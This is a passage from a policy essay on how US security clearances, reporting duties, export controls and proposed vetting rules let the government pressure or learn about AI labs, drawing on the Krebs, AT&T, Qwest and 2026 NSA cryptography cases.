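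This protection has two large gaps for staff at an AI lab. First, it restrains only government officials, so it does not stop a lab manager from sending DCSA a spiteful report about a whistleblower. The employee would have to challenge the manager's conduct under the contractor whistleblower laws, which exclude much intelligence work. Second, the protection applies only to disclosures made through lawful channels, so it does not cover a researcher who signs an open letter about military AI or speaks to a journalist about unclassified matters.

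The final appeal also stays within the executive branch. That is a serious weakness if the President ordered the clearance removed, because the Director of National Intelligence reports to the President.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defense agency. Trump fired him in November 2020, after Krebs refused to support the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the presidential election. By 2025 Krebs was chief intelligence and public policy officer at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

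On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, which gave agencies three main orders:

- Revoke any active clearance that Krebs held.
- Suspend any active clearances held by people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review of whether those clearances were in the national interest.
- Review Krebs's conduct in government and all of CISA's activities over the previous six years.

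The memorandum accused Krebs of censoring conservative views and of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the election was rigged. It made no accusation against anyone else at SentinelOne. A second order, signed the same day, took the same action against Miles Taylor, another former official. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025), the order also suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania because of the university's association with Taylor.

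The order was to suspend SentinelOne's clearances, though some news reports described them as revoked or canceled. The company said "less than 10" of its employees had clearances and promised to cooperate with any review, according to Help Net Security's *Trump orders revocation of security clearances for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne*. Krebs may not have had an active clearance. He did not answer when a reporter asked whether he did, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*.

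Krebs resigned from SentinelOne within about a week. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Cyber Chief Targeted by Trump Vows to Fight Administration* (2025) reported that he wanted to challenge the administration full-time. It is not known whether the company pressed him to leave. The memorandum set no deadline for the clearance review, and coverage that April didn't report a result.

Other companies mostly kept quiet, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged them to speak up. A few supporters had begun to speak out by the time Security Boulevard published *Public Support Emerges for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne After Trump Memo* (2025).

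The same method could put more pressure on an AI lab that depends on classified work. If the government suspended the clearance of one of the three officials who must be eligible for the lab to keep its facility clearance, the lab might have to replace that person quickly or risk its contracts. Suspending the clearances of a dozen engineers could halt a deployment that only they knew how to maintain. The lab could end the pressure by parting with whichever employee had annoyed the government.

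### Whether the government needs this freedom

The government argues that a clearance is not a right. If officials learn that an engineer may be working for a foreign intelligence service, they need to cut off her access that day. Waiting for proof could expose the secret, and the evidence may itself be too sensitive to show a court. The government also maintains that losing a clearance is not a punishment. Under the 1960 order, a denial is not a finding that the person is disloyal.

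That is a good argument for fast suspensions and a low standard of proof, but a much weaker justification for what happened at SentinelOne. SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to judge each case "on its own merits", but the memorandum picked out people by their employer. Working with a critic of the President is not a security concern under any of the 13 guidelines.

Critics of the memorandum feared it would make others afraid to speak, and the industry's silence suggests they had reason to. A company can give in to the pressure without ever losing a clearance case, by deciding that hiring or defending a particular person is no longer worth the trouble. Court review of individual decisions would not fully solve this, because most companies would still prefer to avoid a dispute. A rule against suspending people's clearances solely because of where they work would help more, and it would still let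 the government act against someone it had a specific reason to distrust.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the government put pressure on an AI developer by other means. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Department of Defense to rule out the use of its model Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department insisted that the contract allow "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the administration canceled its government contracts and labeled it a supply-chain risk (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

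Nolan's article does not mention any action against the clearances of Anthropic's employees. That is only weak evidence that there was none, because agencies do not normally announce that they have suspended an engineer's clearance. The canceled contracts may have had a similar effect anyway, by ending the access of employees who were cleared for that work.

The article also reports no clearance action against employees at other companies who took Anthropic's side. More than 30 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported its case in a court filing, and nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing the same two limits. Any of them who held clearances risked more than their colleagues. Anthropic could ask a judge to overturn the supply-chain label, but under *Egan* an engineer who lost her clearance after signing the letter would find it much harder to get a judge to examine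 the reasons.

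## What the government can learn about a lab through cleared staff

A lab's cleared employees regularly send the government information, mostly about their own lives. The rules require them to report trips, friends and debts, but not what the lab is building. Some of their reports still involve the lab's business, and an agency can learn far more from an employee who is willing to talk.

### Six channels

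| Channel | Sender | Content | Recipient | Does the employer see it? | Is it compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Cleared employee | Foreign travel and contacts, finances, family | Agency that sponsors the clearance | Usually, because the FSO relays them | Yes |
| Reports on colleagues | Cleared employee | Worrying behavior by other cleared people | FSO, who forwards what the rules require | Yes, unless the employee uses a government hotline | Yes |
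| Company reports | The company, through its FSO | Adverse information, suspicious contacts, security violations, ownership changes, cyber incidents | Agency overseeing the company; the FBI for possible espionage | Yes | Yes |
| Record checks | Police, courts, credit bureaus and other record keepers | Arrests, debts, travel, suspicious transactions | DCSA | Often not | In effect, because eligibility depends on consent |
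| Manuscripts for review | Current and former holders of access | Unpublished writing on classified, intelligence or official matters | The reviewing agency, which may consult others | Not necessarily | Yes, if the author's agreement or agency rules require review |
| Voluntary talks | Any willing employee | Whatever the employee chooses to say | Any agency | Only if someone tells it | No |

"The employer" in the table mostly means the FSO and a few security staff. A research director would not normally read a colleague's travel report.

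Little of what the government learns about a lab through cleared staff is technical. Prepublication review is the main way staff can be required to disclose technical information. If a former NSA mathematician has to submit a code-breaking paper that she wrote at a lab, the agency receives the lab's unpublished result. But few employees have signed agreements that require this review, and the duty covers only subjects close to their government work.

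The government can also learn about part of a lab when the lab reports a cyberattack. Under the reporting section of the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared defense contractor that reports an incident on a classified system must describe the intruder's technique and summarize any Defense Department information at risk. It must also include a sample of the malicious software if it has isolated one.

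The department's right to check what an intruder took from an AI developer could bring government investigators close to valuable research, but they could not use that access to study a commercial model that happened to be on the same network.

### The case for a narrow channel

An appendix to SEAD 3 lists what 19 kinds of report must contain. Almost all the entries are names, dates, countries, sums of money and reasons. For example, an employee involved in a foreign business has to give only the nature of the involvement, the countries and the name of the business. No entry covers model weights, test results or research plans. The closest is the entry for attempted elicitation, which requires the employee to state what type of information the other person wanted.

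Employees also owe these reports only to the agency that sponsors their clearance or designated their position as sensitive. An engineer with a Defense Department clearance does not have to tell the Commerce Department about her foreign friends, even if Commerce is writing export rules for her lab's models.

The company's duties are broader. It must give its overseeing agency "complete information" for judging whether classified information is adequately protected. An inspector could cite that duty to ask how the lab separates classified work from its other systems, but would have a weak case for using it to ask how the lab trained a new chatbot.

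Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, also bars intelligence agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons". That term includes American companies unless a foreign government directs and controls them. An agency that used its cleared contacts to follow a US lab's research, with no foreign intelligence purpose, would have difficulty justifying that under the order. But the order also lets agencies collect information with the consent of the person concerned, which may permit voluntary talks.

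### The case for a wider one

The catch-all clause in SEAD 3 requires cleared employees to report any activity that raises doubts about another cleared person's eligibility. An employee may have to describe the work to explain why a colleague's conduct worries her. If a cleared manager tells her to leave a failed safety test out of a report to the Defense Department, she can hardly report him without mentioning the test, so the government would learn about it as evidence of his dishonesty.

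The clause does not help an agency that only wants to know how the lab's tests are going, and it does not cover a manager without a clearance.

Agency heads can add to the list, because SEAD 3 lets them require "additional or more detailed reporting" from the covered individuals they are responsible for. The directive does not restrict the subjects, but any added requirement must rest on authority that the agency head already has under law or regulation. An agency could probably require more detail about contacts with a particular country's AI companies. A requirement to report the lab's own research would need some other legal basis, and the lab would have good reason to fight it.

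A better argument for the wide reading is that many small reports together reveal more than each does alone. A lab with 200 cleared employees who each take two foreign trips a year would generate 400 itineraries, some naming foreign companies and the reasons for meeting them. Other reports would show which researchers are close friends, who lives with whom, and who has family abroad. If the government sorted all these reports by employer, it would have a partial map of the lab's staff and foreign ties, including people who never applied for a clearance.

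The government has made this kind of argument about its own secrets. In a 1978 surveillance case, which Judge Walker (2006) recounts in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp*, a federal appeals court accepted that even "seemingly innocuous" facts can be part of a mosaic that may show an analyst how a hidden program works. Someone could presumably piece together a company's secrets in the same way.

The reports would leave large gaps, though, because most of a lab's staff file none and contractors need not report ordinary working relationships with foreign colleagues. The reports also contain much more about people than about projects. They could help an agency work out whom to approach, but someone would still have to tell it what the lab was doing.

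### Sharing between agencies

The rule that employees report only to their sponsor limits their paperwork, but it doesn't prevent the sponsor from passing a report on. ODNI included two sharing clauses in section I of the directive:

- Under I.2.f, agencies must analyze reported information that raises a security, counterintelligence or law enforcement concern, act on it, and share it "as appropriate" with authorized officials in those fields or in insider threat work.
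- Under I.2.g, an agency must share information that could cost someone their eligibility with security or counterintelligence officials at any other agency with a "direct interest" in that person. An agency has a direct interest if the person works for or within it, or if it has granted the person access.

An engineer may have a Defense Department clearance and access to a CIA program. If she reports a relationship with someone she suspects of spying, the Defense Department would have to tell the CIA because her eligibility is in doubt. It could also tell the FBI, which has no link to her job but investigates espionage. If she reports a routine holiday in Portugal, the department has no reason under either clause to send the report anywhere.

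The clauses therefore let agencies share worrying reports fairly widely, but allow little sharing of ordinary ones. They do not authorize an agency to send cleared employees' travel reports to officials who want to know about the lab's business plans. But "as appropriate" leaves a lot to the agency's judgment, and the directive does not require anyone to notify the employee or the lab when a report is shared.

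The directive also protects people better than it protects companies. It requires agencies to have safeguards for privacy and civil liberties but doesn't mention trade secrets. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees from disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. That law should keep a lab's secrets from its competitors, but it does less to stop one agency from lawfully sharing them with another.

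### Voluntary talks

An agency that wants to know about a lab's research would do better to ask someone than to read travel reports.

The government learns almost nothing from some debriefings. When an employee leaves a classified program, a security officer reminds her that she must keep its secrets, and she signs a form acknowledging this. Other debriefings are interviews about a trip. A counterintelligence officer may want to know whom a researcher met at a conference in Vienna and what they asked her. SEAD 3 already requires her to report suspicious incidents and unplanned contacts with foreign citizens, so she cannot treat those questions as optional, but she can decline to give her opinion of a foreign lab's research.

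People without clearances have such conversations too. For decades, the CIA has interviewed American travelers and business people who agree to describe what they saw abroad. A clearance makes the conversation easier because the officer knows the government has already vetted the employee, and can explain a classified concern to her if she has the right access and a need to know.

FBI interviews are also normally voluntary. Without a subpoena or other court process, a lab employee can refuse to answer an agent's questions about her employer, but if she does answer, lying can be a crime.

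A cleared employee has less freedom to refuse questions when the interview concerns her own eligibility. Under the government's adjudicative guidelines, she will normally lose her clearance if she refuses to give full and truthful answers to lawful questions in a clearance investigation. It can be hard to tell this kind of interview from one about the lab. An official who asks why she met a German company may be checking her foreign ties or may be curious about the lab's plans, and an honest answer may reveal both. She can ask which kind of interview it is and whether she has to answer.

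#### What an agency may request

An official may ask a willing employee about nearly anything, including foreign recruiters, security weaknesses and how a model works. She can agree to talk about herself, but she has no right to give away the lab's trade secrets. The trade secret immunity does not protect her if she explains a training method just because an intelligence officer finds it interesting.

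The officer would face less legal risk than the employee. The federal trade secret statute exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by a government body, so the lab could have a claim against its employee but none under that statute against the agency that asked her.

If the government asks a cleared employee to search her employer's files and take some, courts can treat this as a government search, which normally requires a warrant or the consent of someone with authority over the files. Executive Order 12333 also generally bars people from participating in an American organization on behalf of an intelligence agency without telling the organization's officials. Agencies can make exceptions under procedures approved by the Attorney General, so the order does not rule out a secret source inside a lab.

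#### The need for goodwill

A cleared specialist's job may depend on the agency whose officer is questioning her. She may be waiting for a decision on an alert or hoping for access to another program. Declining an informal chat about her employer is not a ground for losing a clearance, but she could worry that it will be held against her even if the officer makes no threat. That worry is reasonable because courts rarely review clearance decisions.

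It is hard to know how much these conversations matter. Some employees would talk even without a clearance, because they are worried about the lab or want to help their country. Others may become more careful, because a clearance gives them more to lose from a mistake. Agencies also have little reason to publicize successful conversations. Still, these conversations are the most plausible way for clearances to give the government research information that the reporting rules do not require.

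A lab can reduce the pressure by telling staff in advance how to handle such approaches. It could let them decline politely and refer the officer to the company's lawyers, while making clear that they can still report crimes and dangers. Banning all contact with officials would be a mistake because it could violate whistleblower laws and interfere with required reports.

### AT&T's cleared technicians

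Telecommunications companies had cleared employees and valuable data long before AI labs did. AT&T disclosed in the 2000s that it worked on classified contracts and that thousands of its employees held clearances.

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician for more than 22 years. In an interview for Frontline's *Mark Klein*, he said that staff received an email in the summer of 2002 telling them to expect a visitor from the NSA. Klein opened the door to the visitor, who had come to interview a management-level technician for a special job. According to Klein's sworn declaration, which Walker quotes in part, another NSA agent came in the fall of 2003 to ask one technician whether a colleague was suitable to take over the job.

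The job was in a locked room at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Klein wrote in *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, a 2004 statement, that only people with an NSA clearance could enter, which in practice meant one technician. Company wiring documents showed a cabinet of optical splitters on the floor above. The splitters divided the light signal in AT&T's internet cables and sent a copy of the traffic to the room. Klein got inside once, for about two minutes, when the cleared technician went to get a part, and saw what looked like ordinary telecommunications equipment.

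Salon's *Is the NSA spying on U.S. Internet traffic?* (2006) quotes two former AT&T workers who described a similar room at the Bridgeton, Missouri, center that managed the company's internet network. One of them knew at least three employees who worked inside. Their clearances had taken six months and involved several polygraph tests and interviews with neighbors. He said they were AT&T employees who were "actually doing a job for the government". Neither source had worked in the room, and the article acknowledged that the room's purpose was unknown and could be legal.

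Customers sued, but the courts never publicly established what the cleared technicians did. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2015), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Klein "can only speculate" about who processed the data in the San Francisco room and why. After reading classified filings, the judge added that the customers' account of how the collection worked was substantially inaccurate.

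Four years later the same court ruled for the government on the remaining claims. In its *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment and Denying Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion* (2019), it accepted that the government could not defend the case without grave risk to national security.

Even if Klein was right about the room, the data reached it through cables, not clearance reports. AT&T's own engineers had drawn up the wiring plans. The clearances determined which employees could enter the room and required them to keep quiet, but did not let a technician divert internet traffic without the company's help.

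An AI lab could have a similar arrangement. A few cleared engineers might maintain a classified connection that copied users' conversations with a chatbot, without the researchers who work beside them knowing about it. The lab's cleared executives would have to agree, or the government would need legal power to compel them. Either way, the government would get its information mainly from the connection, and the engineers would mostly keep it running.

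The case also shows how clearances can keep information from the public. Klein could describe the room because he had learned about it without being cleared for it. The government did not claim that his documents were classified, but AT&T wanted them kept under seal as trade secrets. The technician who worked inside would have risked prosecution by disclosing classified details.

### Qwest's chief executive

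At the telephone company Qwest, the chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, had the secret information. He chaired a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications and national security, and his contacts with secret agencies went back to 1997, according to court documents described in *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*.

Nacchio met NSA officials at Fort Meade on February 27, 2001, to discuss an unclassified contract called Groundbreaker. He later claimed that the officials also wanted Qwest to join another program, which the company's top lawyer considered illegal. Nakashima and Eggen reported in *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* that he alleged the government withdrew a $200 million contract when Qwest refused. In an earlier statement that Walker quotes, Nacchio's attorney described what may have been a separate request. The attorney said that the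 government asked for customers' phone records in the fall of 2001, and that Nacchio refused because the government had no warrant.

There are good reasons to be cautious about Nacchio's claim of retaliation. He made it while appealing his conviction on 19 counts of insider trading, over the sale of $52 million in stock, according to CBS News. Court documents unsealed in October 2007 contradicted him, as Henson (2007) reported in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*. A newspaper report quoted in Emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) said that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the consortium that won Groundbreaker.

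This weakens his story, but it doesn't prove that the NSA never punished Qwest, because being one of a dozen vendors is worth less than winning the contract. No jury tested his story, because the trial judge refused to let him present evidence of retaliation.

Qwest's chief financial officer, Robin Szeliga, could not attend one meeting with a government official at the founder's ranch, presumably because she had no clearance, according to a news story reposted in Infowarrior's *Documents*. An agency can thus put a classified request to one or two executives who can seek advice from few colleagues. At an AI lab, those executives might have to decide on access to a model or its users' data without consulting the head of safety.

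By his own account, though, Nacchio refused. His access to secrets gave the government a way to make its request but did not oblige Qwest to agree. In his story, the NSA wanted cooperation that only Qwest could give, and nobody extracted the company's secrets from personal clearance reports.

### Public cases at AI labs

The best-known recent cases at AI developers do not show the government using clearance reports to collect a lab's secrets. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in its conference room, and the company went to the FBI. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were accused of sharing material with a private organization. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government used contracts and a supply-chain label. Information from a cleared employee's reports does not appear in any account of these events.

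The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that no intelligence agency has used a cleared employee to learn about a lab. An agency would probably classify such an operation, and the lab might never find out. An employee who had talked to an intelligence officer about a new model would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

But the government often has easier ways to learn about a lab. It can negotiate for information in a contract, ask to test a model, or use a subpoena. MediaPost reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would send models to the government for security review. An official who can test a model has little need to infer its abilities from engineers' travel plans. Reports from cleared staff and conversations with them would be more useful for learning what a lab has not written down or does not want to hand over, such as an internal disagreement about whether a model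 is safe.

### What flows back to the lab

The government also shares information with labs, and only people with clearances can receive some of it. An agency may know which foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a lab's staff, or how that service plans to break into the lab's servers. If a warning would expose a source, the agency may give it only to a cleared security chief.

Labs have reason to want such warnings. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it expected more job applications from people using false identities. The company also warned investors that foreign states and competitors could pressure its employees. A lab is unlikely to discover by itself that a foreign government plans to threaten an engineer's parents.

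A lab employee who receives the government's warnings also takes on obligations. SEAD 3's definition of a covered individual includes people at private companies whom the government has given access under a 2010 executive order on sharing classified information outside the federal government. A security chief who gets a clearance only to hear about threats could therefore still have to report his travel and foreign contacts. Officials who warn him may also ask about the lab's defenses, and he will want to answer some of their questions to get useful advice.

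Cleared staff may also learn what the government wants to buy. Nacchio's defense was that he was optimistic about Qwest because he had reason to expect secret government contracts that other top insiders didn't know about, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Wiretapping Flap Puts Phone Firms Under Fire* (2006). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the same problem could arise there. A cleared executive at a listed lab who learns of a large classified contract may be unable to tell investors about it, and would need legal advice before trading the company's stock.

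## Proposals to clear or vet more AI researchers

Some labs want more of their staff to hold clearances so they can receive the government's warnings about spies. In its March 2025 recommendations for a national AI plan, Anthropic asked the White House for faster clearances for people in the industry and for classified channels for sharing threat information with labs. Clearing a few security staff at each company would make much of this sharing possible.

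Proposals made in 2026 would affect research teams at AI companies. The NSA is considering a rule that would require cryptographers at these companies to hold clearances to continue some of their own work. Other proposals would have companies vet researchers more closely, perhaps with government help, without changing who needs a clearance.

### How company vetting differs from a clearance

An employer may vet people before giving them access to something valuable, such as model weights. The vetting can resemble a clearance investigation, with a long questionnaire and questions about relatives abroad, but it does not create obligations to the government.

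| | Security clearance | Company vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The employer |
| Who can pass | US citizens, with rare exceptions | Anyone the employer may lawfully hire |
| Source of the duties | SEAD 3, the NISPOM rule and agreements with the government | The employment contract and company policy |
| Who can waive them | Only the government | The employer |
| Challenging a refusal | A statement of reasons and, for contractors' staff, a hearing | Whatever the company offers, plus employment law |

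The separation is incomplete because a cleared company must report adverse information its own vetting finds about an employee eligible for access to classified information.

### The NSA's draft rules on cryptography

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA became interested after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told it they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

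Reuters reported on December 6, 2026, that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Two anonymous sources in the story, which Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), say that Google's research nearly stopped in November. One of them says that Anthropic's has been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

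The NSA has also shared draft rules with the companies. They could include three things:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Commercial users would have less ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic say they already restrict their customers in this way.

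Reuters could not determine whether the government means these to be formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions. The government has rarely used a clearance requirement to restrict theoretical science. Such a requirement would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

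Existing rules offer little support for clearing or vetting more AI researchers. The NISPOM rule lets a company request a clearance only when an employee needs access for a classified contract, and a lab that studies ciphers with its own money has no such contract. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the NSA's director to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to those models. The order does not require anyone at a lab to hold a clearance, and its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

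The NSA could pay for the research and write the clearance requirement into the contract, though a lab could turn the contract down. Congress could make the requirement law. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography, could threaten export controls on labs that refuse. Or the labs could agree voluntarily, as they seem to have done with the pause.

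OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounds ready to agree. On a podcast broadcast the day Reuters published its story, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. But he described encryption as something of a special case, so his remarks do not show that he supports clearing AI researchers in general. Reuters' sources say the pause has frustrated cryptographers and AI researchers.

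### What a newly cleared cryptographer would owe

Suppose the rule takes effect, and an American cryptographer at a lab who has never worked for the government needs a top secret clearance to continue her project. The reported draft does not specify a clearance level, but top secret with SCI access is a reasonable guess for code-breaking.

While a researcher's clearance application was pending, she would have to report her foreign travel, close foreign friends, some family and money matters, and certain behavior by cleared colleagues. She would also consent to continuous vetting. She would sign the SF 312 before seeing anything classified, and for access to SCI she would also sign the form that requires prepublication review for life.

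How much the secrecy agreements would affect a researcher depends on what the government classifies. If she needs a clearance only as a condition for doing her own research, she could be eligible for access to government secrets without ever seeing one. She would file reports about her private life but have little to submit for review. If the government classified the project itself, the agreements would cover most of her daily work, including her own proofs.

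The government probably could not do that on its own authority. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A result that a lab reaches with its own staff, models and money does not meet either condition unless the lab gives the government control of it by contract. The terms on which a lab accepted the NSA's rules could therefore matter more than the clearances.

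The government would learn much more about a lab from the first look than from a cleared employee's travel reports, because the NSA would receive the research itself. As described, the first look applies to findings rather than people, so it could cover a discovery made by an uncleared employee or an AI model.

Reuters' account leaves out what would count as significant, how long the NSA could hold a finding, and when the companies that need to fix the weakness would learn of it. The last point is sensitive because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a weakness stay unfixed.

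The clearance process could also be too slow. A first top secret clearance takes about eight months on average, while one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Unless the government quickly granted temporary eligibility, the cryptographer could wait for permission for more than twice the length of the lead she was supposed to protect.

### Colleagues who cannot get a clearance

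Suppose she started the project with a French cryptographer who has a green card. Geo News reported that if the rule takes effect, US companies would have to seek exemptions for such people or restrict key research to American staff. One source said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

The limited authorization available to some foreign nationals would probably not help him, because it cannot cover top secret or intelligence information. He could become a citizen, which takes years, or move to another team. His colleague could no longer discuss the project with him, even the parts he invented.

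But he would still remember his work. He has signed nothing with the US government, so if he moved back to Paris, only export controls and his confidentiality agreement with the lab could stop him from continuing it there. The rule would therefore exclude the people the government has the least control over, and give some of them a reason to leave.

### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Foreign staff at one lab have already lost access to its models without any clearance rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic it needed a license to export or transfer two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied to every destination and to all foreign persons, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department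 lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

Khawam and Schnabel describe the episode in Just Security and warn that the government could do the same to any lab's next model. They also cite a report by The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from frontier models. The industry objected, and the June 2 order did not include the idea.

The letter relied on the "deemed exports" rule in US export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule applies based on nationality, regardless of whether the person is trustworthy. But export law normally treats green-card holders as US persons, whereas clearances normally require citizenship. The French cryptographer could probably have kept using Mythos 5 in June, but he could not get the clearance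 the NSA has in mind.

### Memorandum 11's offer of help

About a week before the letter, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI in national security. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

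The memorandum does not explain what this assistance would be. An agency could advise a lab on a questionnaire, or check the lab's job applicants against intelligence files and tell it whom to avoid. Agencies don't have to offer either, because the partnerships "may" include vetting help, and companies can decline it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, likewise puts "willing" in quotation marks. Section 4(c), which contains the offer, does not mention clearances or give lab employees any duties.

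Two less noticed provisions could lead to more clearances. One directs the Office of Personnel Management to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of AI specialists outside government who would help federal agencies when needed. The memorandum does not explicitly require members to hold clearances, but a lab researcher who joined would need one to work on classified problems. The other provision calls for a classified annex, which could contain more about lab staff than the public can see.

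### Other measures in 2026

The voluntary review system that grew out of the June 2 order also affects lab staff, though apparently not through vetting. Companies agreed to it in August, and the administration does not plan to publish it. According to an Axios report quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), a model under review would stay in a high-security environment that logs access for up to 30 days, and the company's employees "would be limited from accessing models". The June 2 order calls for "insider-risk" protections when developers share models with the government, but it does not define them.

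On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these is a staff vetting requirement, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

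An executive order signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Neither Mascellino nor Compton reports anything in the order about vetting, but anyone searching for later federal rules on lab staff may need to use the new term.

### Graduated vetting

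Khawam and Schnabel want labs to vet foreign employees according to what each person can reach. Their model is the technology control plan, a set of written procedures that defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. They propose roughly three levels of scrutiny:

1. Most employees would get only a check of their immigration status and a comparison with government watch lists.
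2. Employees who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face questions about "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens, and business ties.
3. The few employees who could copy raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and accept continuous vetting. The lab would judge them by an adapted version of SEAD 4, the government's own clearance guidelines.

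The plan also covers information that internal models generate on request. An employee could get a model to write something that export law controls, and file access logs would not record it. Labs should therefore log the prompts and outputs of internal models.

Just Security notes that the SL5 Standard for AI Security takes a similar approach, with graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels in a scheme that the research organization RAND published in 2024, and is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. A lab that adopted the standard would be setting rules for its own staff, so an engineer who passed even the strictest checks would take on no new obligations to the government.

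Labs would need to adapt SEAD 4 with some care, because it was written mainly for US citizens and treats a preference for a foreign country as a reason for concern. It is normal for a French researcher to vote in France and hope to retire there, so labs would have to assess whether she is likely to pass on model weights rather than whether she is loyal to the United States.

#### California law and export licenses

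Most frontier labs are in California, where an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone must tell that person the nature of the inquiry and get written permission. The person may also request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would not want a candidate to read a counterintelligence assessment.

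Khawam and Schnabel suggest two solutions. Under Memorandum 11, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

The first solution could leave an employee worse off than someone who is denied a clearance. If an agency quietly advised a lab against a researcher, she might get neither a statement of reasons nor a hearing, and learn only that the lab had given the job to someone else. If the agency had confused her with someone with the same name, she would have no chance to point out the mistake. If agencies help labs with vetting, they should at least offer some way to correct errors.

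Vetting also cannot replace an export license where the law requires one. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Citizens of partner countries have exceptions, but Chinese citizens have no comparable one, and the policy under the separate rules for military technology is to deny licenses for them. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep some people out of weapons-related tests altogether.

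### Espionage and shared warnings

The main reason to vet more people is that foreign governments want what labs have. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Constantin reported that the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, said big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries.

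The recording device at OpenAI strengthened such fears. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a post on the conservative blog HotAir, presented the engineer as a spy, although prosecutors did not charge the engineer with espionage. The title also invites readers to suspect foreign staff as a group, which one arrest cannot justify.

Closer vetting might have helped in that case, since a review of the engineer's foreign contacts could have brought up his reported dealings with a member of the Saudi royal family. But a lab that copied its list of countries from the export rules would have focused on places such as China, Russia and Iran, and might not have asked about Saudi Arabia.

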